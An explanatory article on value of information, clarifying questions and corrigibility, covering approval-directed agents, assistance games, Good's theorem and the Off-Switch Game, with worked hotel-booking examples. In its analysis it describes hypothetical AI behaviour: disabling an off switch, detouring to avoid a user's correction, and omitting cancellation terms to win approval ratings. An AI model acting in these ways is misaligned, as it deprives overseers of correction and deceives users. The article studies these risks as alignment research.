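# Value of information and clarifying questions in AI systems that seek a user's approval

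## What does it mean for an AI to seek a user's true approval?

In decision theory, the value of information measures how much better a choice is likely to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, apply the concept to systems that serve a user without knowing exactly what she wants. Such a system can act on its best guess, or it can ask her and choose once she has answered. Whether it has a reason of its own to ask depends on the goal its designers gave it, which in several designs is some version of what the user would approve of.

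Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to arrange a trip to a conference. The assistant finds a cheap room near the venue, but the booking cannot be cancelled. Travellers differ on whether the saving is worth giving up the option to cancel, and the assistant does not know which she would prefer.

### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed one design for such cases in 2014, which he called approval-directed behaviour. In his example, a person named Hugh oversees an AI named Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano defined this rating as the score between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh need not actually rate the action, since Arthur works from a prediction.

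The few hours of reflection are a compromise. A hasty judgment misses things, but Christiano also worried that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in ways Hugh would now find strange. An afternoon of reflection stays close to ordinary life and is easier to predict.

A user's *true approval* of an action is the rating she would give it if she understood it and had time to consider it. Her *reported approval* is the rating, click or reply that she actually gives. The two can easily differ. Suppose the assistant books the room and sends a message that mentions the price and the short walk to the venue. The user reads it between two meetings and taps the thumbs-up. If she had noticed that she could not cancel, and thought about how often her plans change, she would have told the assistant not to book the room.

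Unlike Arthur, an AI that pursues an outcome ranks actions by how well their consequences serve a fixed target. If the target is a cheap trip, the assistant books the room, and the user's opinion of the booking matters only if her objections might get in the way. Christiano expected mistakes in the approval-directed design to be milder, though he gave only informal reasons. If an apathetic Hugh rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave listlessly, and Hugh would probably notice and correct it, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong target has an incentive to hide the error.

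Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good, even when it could find better ones. True approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a decision is right. A weak player can study the board for three hours and still approve of a losing move.

An approval-directed AI is easy to confuse with one that maximises the ratings it receives, but they are different. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that human annotators prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that annotators can give good marks to unhelpful actions that fool them, which rewards deception. In the hotel case, if users tap the thumbs-up more often when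 the message leaves out the cancellation terms, training on those taps favours leaving the terms out. An approval-directed assistant lacks this incentive because it asks how the user would rate the plan of sending her an incomplete message if she understood that plan. The user as she is now would presumably rate it badly.

How far a real training method can capture this is still an open question. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) names Christiano's agent as a similar target and tests a version of it in which an overseer scores each step by how useful she expects it to be, and training ignores what happens afterwards. In three small test environments, this prevented multi-step schemes for earning undeserved reward that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced. It does not prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, because a flattering answer wins the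 overseer's approval in a single step. Her score is still reported approval, so the method inherits her mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues also do not recommend the method for the systems of their day, because they thought its benefits did not justify the likely loss of performance.

### Probabilities over what the user wants

Arthur works with *expected* ratings because it cannot be certain what Hugh would say. The hotel assistant is also uncertain about its user's rating, so it can do the same. Suppose ratings run from −10 to +10. On reflection, the user would rate the booking +10 if she cares most about price and −10 if she cares most about being free to cancel. In either case, she would rate leaving the room unbooked 0.

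Before it has any particular evidence about her, the assistant assigns a 60 per cent probability to her caring most about price and 40 per cent to her caring most about flexibility. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. The expected rating of booking is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. This is more than 0, so an assistant that had to choose on these figures would book. Decision theorists call a numerical measure of how good a result is its *utility*, and the probability-weighted average of the possible utilities the *expected utility*. Here the utility is the user's true approval.

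Now the assistant finds that on her last trip she paid extra for a train ticket she could cancel. We assume that one in five price-minded travellers would do that, and three in five of those who value flexibility. Out of 100 users like her, 60 are price-minded, and 12 of them would have bought the flexible ticket. The other 40 value flexibility, and 24 of them would have bought it. Of the 36 buyers, 12 are price-minded, so the probability that she is price-minded falls from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. This revised probability is called the *posterior*. The expected rating of booking drops to about −3.3, so the assistant does not book the room.

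An answer to a question counts as evidence in the sum, as the train ticket did, and its weight depends on how likely each kind of user would be to give that answer.

The ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it assumes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best available action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99. An AI that knew only which option a user would like best could not tell a slightly worse option from a disastrous one, and could not judge when a question is worth the user's time.

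### Act-based agents and corrigibility

In a later essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Christiano groups the approval-directed agent with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what she would prefer them to do. He calls all of these *act-based agents*. They serve the user's short-term preferences, meaning what she wants done now as a step towards whatever else she wants. A chess player may want to castle, to keep her bishop, to win the game and to lead a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent serves the wants near the start of that list. Christiano concedes that he cannot say exactly where narrow preferences end and broad ones begin. The short-term preferences that count are still those the user would have on reflection, not her impulses.

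Some of these preferences concern the AI's own conduct. A user probably wants her assistant to tell her the truth, to stop when she says stop, and often to check with her before it spends her money. Christiano's argument relies heavily on such preferences being easy to predict. An AI whose picture of its user is mistaken but roughly right will still work out that it should ask her what to do and should not manipulate her, and it can then correct its other mistakes, partly by asking.

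Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that a system might learn to predict users through a general rule, for instance that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and then do something irreversible because its version of the quantity was slightly wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being and that a capable system should notice that. Ryan Carey made the objection more precise in a comment on the same page. A small error in predicting approval may well be harmless when the choice is among ordinary human actions, but an AI that searches hard for the action with the highest predicted approval is likely to find one where the prediction is wrong. Carey's point seems hard to dismiss, since a search for the highest score favours overestimates. It applies more to an assistant that can invent its own plans than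 to one choosing between two hotels.

The broader property here is *corrigibility*. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word "in the broadest possible sense", for an AI that helps its user find out whether she built the right AI, correct her mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, and keep effective control of her resources. Such an AI also helps her "make better decisions and clarify" her preferences, and it continues to help in all these ways over time. Writers on AI safety often use the word more narrowly, such as for an AI that does not resist being switched off.

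Christiano lists clarifying preferences, along with better decisions, as a service to the user, who may not be clear about her own preferences. A question about cancellation terms could give the assistant evidence, and it may also prompt the user to consider something she had overlooked.

According to Christiano, an act-based agent needs no special mechanism to be corrigible. If the agent serves its user's short-term preferences, and she prefers that it switch off when she presses the off button, it switches off. If such an agent is less corrigible than its user would like, it must be mistaken about what she wants.

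### Assistance games

The other main design starts from the user's preferences themselves and doesn't use predicted ratings of actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates it as it watches what she does. This is called an *assistance game*, and the 2016 version is also known as CIRL. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the players differ in their information, because they share a goal that the person knows and the AI system has to learn by interacting with her.

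The robot's fixed aim is to get the human what she wants. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should help her get it without coming to want coffee itself. It can learn by talking with her as well as by watching her. She can explain where she keeps the spare beans, and it can ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

An example about office supplies from the same paper shows how both players gain from this exchange. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumed she was choosing this way would conclude that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she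 gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody told them to.

For some years, researchers could solve such games only in very small settings. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks off one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed. It learns from the player's actions, without conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the framework to assistants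 that converse, and penalizes them both for wrong actions and for the effort the user spends reading and answering questions.

A robot in an assistance game and an approval-directed agent can act differently. The robot's reward depends on how things actually turn out for the human, so it may take a step whose point she would not see even after thinking about it for an afternoon. An approval-directed agent would not take that step. The two designs are alike when it comes to asking questions, because in both the AI serves something that it cannot observe directly but that the user can tell it about.

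### The argument for asking

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, summarises the starting point in his book *Human Compatible*. In the three principles quoted in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Behaviour includes answering questions, so the machine can learn about preferences by asking.

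An AI that chooses by the user's true approval, but is unsure which action she would truly approve of, may choose wrongly. Her answer to a question is evidence about which action that is. If the AI can still change its plan, it can expect to do better by her after hearing the answer, provided that some possible answer would change what it does and that asking is little trouble for her. Decision theory has a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. An assistant that aims only for a cheap trip has no use for her views on cancellation, and one that maximises her clicks can use them only so far as they help it win clicks. An assistant that aims at what she would approve of on reflection, and is uncertain what that is, has a reason to ask even if no designer adds a rule telling it to.

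## Why is an answer worth having before acting?

The more the assistant expects the user's answer to improve its choice, the stronger its reason to ask. In the hotel example, the assistant expected a rating of 2 if it booked at once. Suppose it asks the user first, and she knows what she wants and says so. There is a 60 per cent chance that she cares most about price, in which case it books the room and the rating is 10. There is a 40 per cent chance that she wants to be able to cancel, in which case it doesn't book the room and the rating is 0. Asking first therefore has an expected rating of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than booking at once.

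Those 4 points are the *value of information*, which is the expected value of choosing after the answer minus the expected value of the best choice now. The assistant can calculate it before asking, using only the probability of each reply and what it would do after hearing it.

### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard of Stanford University showed how to price information in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal something the decision-maker is unsure about. The fee is worth paying if it is less than the amount the clairvoyant's help would add to expected profit.

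In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid any value from 0 to 2. If the company bids below its rivals, it earns its bid minus its cost; otherwise it earns nothing. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. If the clairvoyant revealed the cost, the company could adjust its bid and raise its expected profit to 28/96. If the clairvoyant revealed the lowest rival bid instead, the company could bid just under it whenever it exceeded the expected cost of 1/2, raising its expected profit to 54/96.

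Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27/96 and knowing the cost only 1/96, although the range of possible rival bids is just twice as wide. Howard explained that the company can do much more with the rival bid, since it can then decide whether to win the contract. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. A company that knows only the rival bid may still win the contract at a loss, but one that also knows its own cost can decline. An assistant considering two questions may likewise underestimate their combined value if it evaluates each one separately.

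### Good's theorem

In both examples the information was worth something. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for anyone who maximises expected utility. This is because someone who has heard the answer can still do whatever she would have done without it, so hearing it cannot lower the expected value of her best choice.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. He splits each action's expected rating by the answer the AI might hear. For an action *a* and an answer *e*, g(a, e) is the part of *a*'s expected rating that comes from cases where the user answers *e*. It is the sum, over everything the user might want, of the probability that she wants it and answers *e*, multiplied by the rating *a* would then have. Every case falls under exactly one answer, so the sum of g(a, e) over all the answers equals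 the expected rating of *a*.

An AI that chooses now has to pick one action for every case. The best it can do is

max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> g(a, e),

which means adding up over the answers first and then picking the action with the highest total.

An AI that waits picks an action separately for each answer. Once it has heard *e*, the expected rating of an action is g(a, e) divided by the probability of *e*. To judge the plan in advance, the AI multiplies the best of these figures by the probability of hearing *e*, which cancels the division. Waiting is therefore worth

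Σ<sub>e</sub> max<sub>a</sub> g(a, e),

where the AI picks the best action for each answer first and then adds up.

Now let *a\** be the best single action for an AI that chooses now. After any particular answer, the best action is at least as good as *a\**, because *a\** is still one of the options. This holds for every answer, so it also holds for the total:

Σ<sub>e</sub> max<sub>a</sub> g(a, e) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> g(a, e).

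The two sides are equal only if *a\** remains a best choice after every possible answer. Otherwise, waiting has a strictly higher expected value.

The train ticket example shows both calculations. Suppose the assistant has not yet checked whether the user bought the flexible ticket on her last trip. Of 100 users like her, 36 would have bought it (12 price-minded users and 24 others) and 64 would not (48 price-minded users and 16 others). The table splits the expected rating of each action by these groups.

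| Action | She bought the ticket | She did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the room | −1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Leave it unbooked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Booking without checking is worth 2.0, the higher of the two totals. Checking first is worth 3.2, because the assistant then doesn't book in the case where booking does badly. Finding out about the ticket is therefore worth the difference, 1.2.

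Others reached the result before Good. Skyrms credits Leonard Savage with a form of it in 1954 and Frank Ramsey with a sketch in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) adds another early version, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem is about expected results, so a true answer can still lead to a worse result than ignorance would have. In a follow-up paper in the same collection, Howard calculated that learning its own cost leaves the bidding company worse off with probability 7/32, or about 22 per cent. For instance, if the company learns that its cost is 0.9, its best bid rises from 1.25 to 1.45. If the lowest rival bid is 1.3, it loses a contract that it would have won without the information, at a profit of 0.35. Similarly, an assistant that asks a sensible question and then books a bad hotel was not necessarily wrong to ask.

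### What the theorem takes for granted

The case for always getting an answer before acting assumes that asking has no drawbacks. It usually has some, because the user must read the question and think about it, so the assistant should weigh the value of the answer against the burden of asking. If interrupting her would lower her rating by 1 point, an answer worth 4 points justifies the question. If she is on stage giving her talk and the interruption would lower her rating by 6 points, the same answer doesn't justify it.

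The theorem also assumes that getting the information doesn't change the options or their value. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello assures Abbott that a match is dry because he has already lit it, a test that used up the match. Similarly, another guest may take a hotel room while the assistant waits for a reply. If the chance of that is one in three, asking first is worth two-thirds of 6, or 4 points, which is still more than the 2 points from booking at once. Asking first is worse only when the chance of losing the room is more than two in three. A question might also change what the user wants, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

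The argument for taking free information assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, in a version of decision theory that treats the state of the world as independent of the choice. Skyrms shows what can go wrong otherwise with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A woman may take an opaque box, or that box plus a transparent one holding $1,000. A fairly reliable psychological test has predicted her choice, and the opaque box holds $1 million if the prediction was that she would leave the transparent one. Otherwise it is empty. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Now the experimenter offers her a free look inside and warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. A follower of the theory would refuse, because she would take both boxes whatever she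 saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. An assistant's decision to ask about a hotel isn't normally evidence about what its user wants, so this exception seems unlikely to matter in the booking case. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an AI that followed one of them might also turn down free information.

Finally, the decision-maker must be certain that she will update her probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. She would do better to decide before the experiment. A compulsive loser, who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option, would also do better to decide beforehand. Both kinds of failure are plausible in software, which can contain a fault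 that records a "no" as a "yes".

Evidence can be worth having even when it is uncertain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to observations that only make a statement more probable, such as a reply half-heard on a bad phone line. A decision-maker can still expect to gain from such evidence, or at least not to lose, provided that she gives it the right weight and remains free to choose afterwards.

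### Alice's hotel

People's preferences usually come in degrees. Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with an example that Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The average is 10, so Rob books if he has to decide alone.

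Rob could instead propose the hotel and let Alice decide. There is a 60 per cent chance that her utility would be zero or more, in which case she approves. Her utility then lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. In the other 40 per cent of cases, she refuses and gets 0. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so her answer is worth 18 − 10 = 8. Rob should ask only if the burden of asking is less than 8 on the same scale.

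We can also find the 8 points by looking only at the bookings Alice would refuse. These make up 40 per cent of cases and would have given her an average utility of −20, so preventing them saves 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. In the other cases, Rob books whether or not he asks, so her answer gains nothing.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40. There is a 90 per cent chance that Alice would approve, in which case booking is worth 45 on average, so asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but her answer adds only 0.5, which a very slight interruption would outweigh.

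The chance of a refusal has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, and the average loss that a refusal prevents has fallen from 20 points to 5. Each is a quarter of what it was, so the answer is worth a sixteenth as much. If the range is 100 points wide and starts at −*x*, with *x* no more than 50, the answer is worth *x*² / 200. It is worth most, 12.5 points, when the range runs from −50 to 50 and Rob has no reason to lean either way. If the range moves further down, the value falls again. Rob's best choice without asking is then to do nothing, and her answer helps by revealing the bookings she would have liked.

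### When an answer could not change the choice

Suppose Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel could be anything from 0 to 100. He is as uncertain as before, since the range is still 100 points wide, but her answer is worth nothing because he would book whatever she told him. If he thought instead that her utility lay between −1 and 1, he would be far less uncertain, but her answer would be worth 0.25, because he would avoid a small mistake in half of the possible cases. A measure of how much an answer reduces uncertainty would wrongly rank the first question above the second.

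Evidence can even change what the AI believes and still be worthless to it. In the conference trip example, suppose that one in five price-minded travellers pay extra for a window seat, and one in four of those who value flexibility do. If the assistant learns that the user paid extra for one, the probability that she is price-minded falls from 60 per cent to about 55. If it learns that she did not, the probability rises to about 62. The expected rating of booking is about 0.9 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so the assistant books either way. The average of these ratings, weighted by the probability of each case, is 2, the same rating the assistant expected before it looked.

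### Perfect and partial information

A clairvoyant gives perfect information, which removes all doubt about a matter, but most real evidence is partial. For the conference trip, perfect information about whether the user is price-minded is worth 4, and the partial evidence from her train ticket is worth 1.2. Howard pointed out that the value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on the value of any actual inquiry into the same matter. An assistant can therefore quickly check whether a perfect answer would be worth the interruption. If it wouldn't, no real question on the subject will be, and the assistant need not work out how to phrase one.

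Alice's "yes" gives Rob only partial information about her utility, because he does not learn whether the hotel is worth 5 to her or 55. This does not matter if his only options are to book the hotel or do nothing, since that choice depends only on whether the hotel's utility to her is above zero.

With a third option, it matters which question Rob asks. Suppose that his range is again −40 to 60 and that he could also book a plainer room, which he knows is worth 20 to Alice. Without asking, he would book the plainer room. If he knew exactly what the expensive hotel was worth to her, he would book it whenever the value was above 20. That happens 40 per cent of the time, and the average value is then 40. Knowing the exact value is therefore worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28, a gain of 8. If he asks only whether she would like the expensive hotel better than no room at all, he books it after a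 "yes", for an average of 30, and books the plainer room after a "no". This is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, a gain of 6. The missing 2 points come from the cases where she says yes although she would have preferred the plainer room. Rob can recover them by asking which of the two rooms she prefers, which is still a question with two possible answers.

### The Off-Switch Game

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that could prevent a person from stopping it. An AI with a fixed goal generally has a reason to do so, because it is unlikely to achieve the goal once switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether an AI whose goal is to serve a human would have the same reason.

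Their game is a small assistance game in which the robot is unsure how much utility, *U*, an action would give the human. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The table shows the payoffs.

| Robot's move | If the human presses the switch | If she does not |
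|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The theorem assumes a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when *U* is zero or more. With such a human, proposing the action and waiting is at least as good in expectation as either of the robot's other moves. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

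The proof follows the hotel calculation. Waiting gives the human *U* when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad. It therefore avoids the harm of bad actions that the robot would cause by acting at once, and keeps the benefit of good actions that it would lose by switching itself off. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts, because it compares waiting with the better of its alternatives. For Rob and the first hotel, the amounts are 8 and 18, so the incentive is 8, the same as the value of Alice's answer. For the second hotel, the incentive is 0.5. The result holds however confident the robot is that the action is good, as long as it is not certain, but the incentive may be tiny.

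Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this reasoning as "exactly analogous" to the theorem about information, because the human's decision reveals whether *U* is positive or negative. However, in Good's theorem the AI hears the answer and then makes its own choice, whereas in the game it lets the human choose. This difference has no effect when the human is rational, because she chooses what the AI would have chosen if it had known *U*. But it matters if she can make mistakes, because an AI that has promised to obey cannot discount an answer it doubts.

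The theorem also assumes that her decision is connected to what is good for her. Suppose the switch turned Rob off at random half the time. Waiting would then be worth 5 to him, compared with 10 for booking at once, so he would do better to book. A robot that treats its user's decision as random in this way has no reason to leave the switch alone.

Uncertainty about goals had seemed unimportant in much AI research because, in the usual models, an agent that is unsure of its reward behaves exactly as it would if it used the average of the possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true only if the agent can never learn more about the reward. Rob can replace the range from −40 to 60 with its average of 10 if he has to choose alone, but if he can ask Alice, the average leaves out the 40 per cent of cases in which she would have stopped him.

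The assumption of a rational human is demanding, because she has to understand the proposal, know whether it is good for her, and answer accordingly. The user who tapped the thumbs-up between two meetings was not rational in this sense. The theorem requires her reported and true approval to agree at least on whether the action is better than nothing, but she reported positive approval when her true approval was negative.

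If the robot is certain of *U*, it learns nothing useful from the human's decision, and waiting is optimal only if she is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do, and the child couldn't judge whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

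A system can be too uncertain to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a company that sells robots to customers with varied preferences, where each robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. Making the robots more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened their incentive to wait but reduced how much good they did. They did the most good when their uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was greater when a robot had more actions to choose from, because it had to work out which one to propose before the human could approve or reject it. Similarly, if Rob had a whole city of hotels to choose from and ignored everything he knew about Alice, he would readily defer to her but would not know which hotel to suggest.

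The human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways of learning what she wants might have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather that information, and then decide whether to act.

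## Does the AI ask because it needs the answer or because the user wants to be asked?

So far the assistant has asked only because an answer would help it choose. A user may also want her assistant to check with her before it spends her money. She would approve of the question itself, even if the assistant could have guessed her reply. Rob might send Alice the same message about the same hotel for either reason. The reason would matter if he thought he already knew her answer, or if he had misunderstood her.

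### A robot that avoids its user

An AI can be unsure what the user wants and still not ask. Christiano gives the example of a robot that delivers an item from a shop. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the item at home and a 40 per cent chance that she wants it at her office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot finds the goal that best explains what the user has done so far and pursues it, so it sets off for her home without asking.

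One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If she saw the robot heading the wrong way, she could tell it, and it would change its goal. But the robot plans with its current goal, which gives a delivery to the office a value of 0. Passing the restaurant has an expected value of 0.6, because there is a 40 per cent chance that she will redirect the robot. Avoiding her has a value of 1. The robot would therefore take a detour to keep out of her sight even if the detour reduced this value by up to 0.4.

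The robot mistakenly treats its best guess as its goal. Christiano sees two ways to correct this and thinks at least one is necessary.

One remedy is to give the robot a fixed goal, defined indirectly as whatever the evidence from all its dealings with the user would show she wants. Her wishes then become an ordinary question of fact, like the shop's opening hours. Going straight home is now worth 0.6 and passing the restaurant is worth 1, so the robot would take a detour to *meet* her even if the detour reduced the value by up to 0.4. The definition has to include evidence the robot hasn't received yet. If it covered only past evidence, the robot would go back to avoiding her.

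The robot can instead learn what the user thinks of its conduct. If someone asked her whether the robot should take a detour around her so that she couldn't correct it, she would say no. A robot that acts on her approval can predict this and won't take the detour. Christiano notes that she has no fundamental interest in how the robot makes its decisions, so her views on this serve as robust instructions. The value of information can still matter, because when deciding what the robot should do, she would consider what it might learn.

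Christiano found the indirect goal intuitively more attractive and fairly easy to implement in simple cases. Implementing it becomes much harder when the robot can't calculate the probabilities it needs. Learning the user's views about conduct seemed less principled to him, but easy to adapt to a system with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

### Learning and acting in one process

The robot in an assistance game has an indirect goal of this kind. A common alternative is *reward learning*, in which a system first learns a reward function from human feedback and then separately works out how to score well on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches. In assistance, a single process covers both learning and acting, so the agent can plan around answers it has not yet heard and put off a question until it knows whether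 the answer matters.

The conference trip shows what this can save. Suppose the assistant hasn't yet looked at the room's terms, and there is a one in five chance that the hotel doesn't allow cancellation. The user's views on flexibility matter only in that case, and her answer is then worth 4 points, as before. She loses 1 point whenever the assistant asks.

Asking at the outset has an expected gain of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so an assistant that had to finish learning before it acted would do better not to ask. An assistant that can ask at any time first checks whether the hotel allows cancellation and asks only if it doesn't. Its expected net gain is 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6.

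In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on assistance games as an intern at UC Berkeley in 2017 writes that the original framework aimed for a policy that properly assisted the person, rather than a correct reward to learn first and optimise afterwards. A robot with such a policy has a reason to act in ways that let the person inform it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues use a similar standard in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where an assistant works with a person repeatedly and sees only what she does. They measure how far the results fall short of what the best pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. An assistant can do well on this measure without knowing preferences that never affect a decision.

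These are reasons to expect an assistant to be more useful and to ask better questions, but they don't directly address whether it would accept correction. The calculation is also difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier studies used around ten or fewer possible reward settings, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### "Consult Hugh"

An approval-directed agent can rate asking a question as it would any other action. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano expects that if the agent, Arthur, misunderstands what his overseer, Hugh, approves of in simple ways, Arthur will be inert. He thinks Hugh can prevent deep misunderstandings by approving of the decision "consult Hugh".

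He gives a small example from his own programming, a function that used a rough rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could then decide which method to use and when to ask him for more examples.

For high-stakes decisions, Christiano goes further and suggests that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, because Arthur will then also consult him when it only thinks it knows. The value of information can't justify such a question to Arthur, who expects to learn nothing from it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that in the standard Off-Switch Game, a robot that knows what its action is worth to the human is indifferent between proposing the action and simply taking it.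 The robot is indifferent because the game has no penalty for proposing. Even a tiny penalty would make it prefer to act, which is the start of the problem of fully updated deference.

Christiano's suggestion can make sense even in terms of the value of information, if the user is the one who calculates it. Suppose Rob is sure that Alice's utility from a hotel is between 0 and 100. By his estimate, her answer is worth nothing. But suppose he is wrong in one in ten of the cases where he is this sure, and that her utility in those cases is spread evenly from −40 to 60. Her answer is then worth 8 points in one case out of ten, or 0.8 on average. If being asked lowers her utility by 0.5, she gains on average from having Rob always ask, although by his estimate asking only makes her worse off.

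If Rob knew his own record, he would include those errors in his probabilities and reach the same conclusion. The rule helps when he doesn't know his record. Alice, or the company that sells Rob, may have seen him be confidently wrong many times and can allow for this without knowing which of his beliefs is wrong this time.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How Rob treats Alice's wish to be asked depends on which of her wants he is trying to learn. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of learner. An *ambitious* learner tries to learn what the user wants in the very long run, well enough to go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Over the coming months, it may take steps quite different from those she would have taken. A *narrow* learner picks up the smaller aims she already has, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing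 anyone. It may help her correct what she would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace her plans with its own.

Alice's wish to be asked is a narrow preference, which she probably has because her trips go better when she has seen the hotel first. An ambitious Rob could work out that reason, conclude that he has found the right hotel this time, and decide not to ask. A narrow Rob would ask simply because she wants to be asked. Not asking spares Alice an interruption if the ambitious Rob is right about the hotel, but if he is wrong, he has skipped the question that would have revealed his mistake.

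Christiano's defence of the narrow approach relies on preferences like this one. People want to remain in effective control of their AI systems, to acquire resources, and to understand better what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to serve these aims and still keep asking its users questions as circumstances change, if they would prefer that. Unlike an ambitious learner, it would not have to settle questions such as how a person should balance her own welfare against other people's. Christiano observes that people are typically very uncertain about such questions and often answer them inconsistently. Asking is therefore likely to help an ambitious learner least with the questions that matter most to its plans.

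Christiano also states the main objection to the narrow approach. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to benefit from them. It isn't clear that an AI which only helps with short-term aims can provide this. He replies that people working with such assistants might be able to form very sophisticated plans themselves. He expects effective narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, but admits that nobody yet understands the relationship between the two very well. A narrow learner would also need a dependable grasp of ideas such as "meaningful control", which would be hard to learn from seeing its user book a few trips.

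### How the user's ratings can rule out a question

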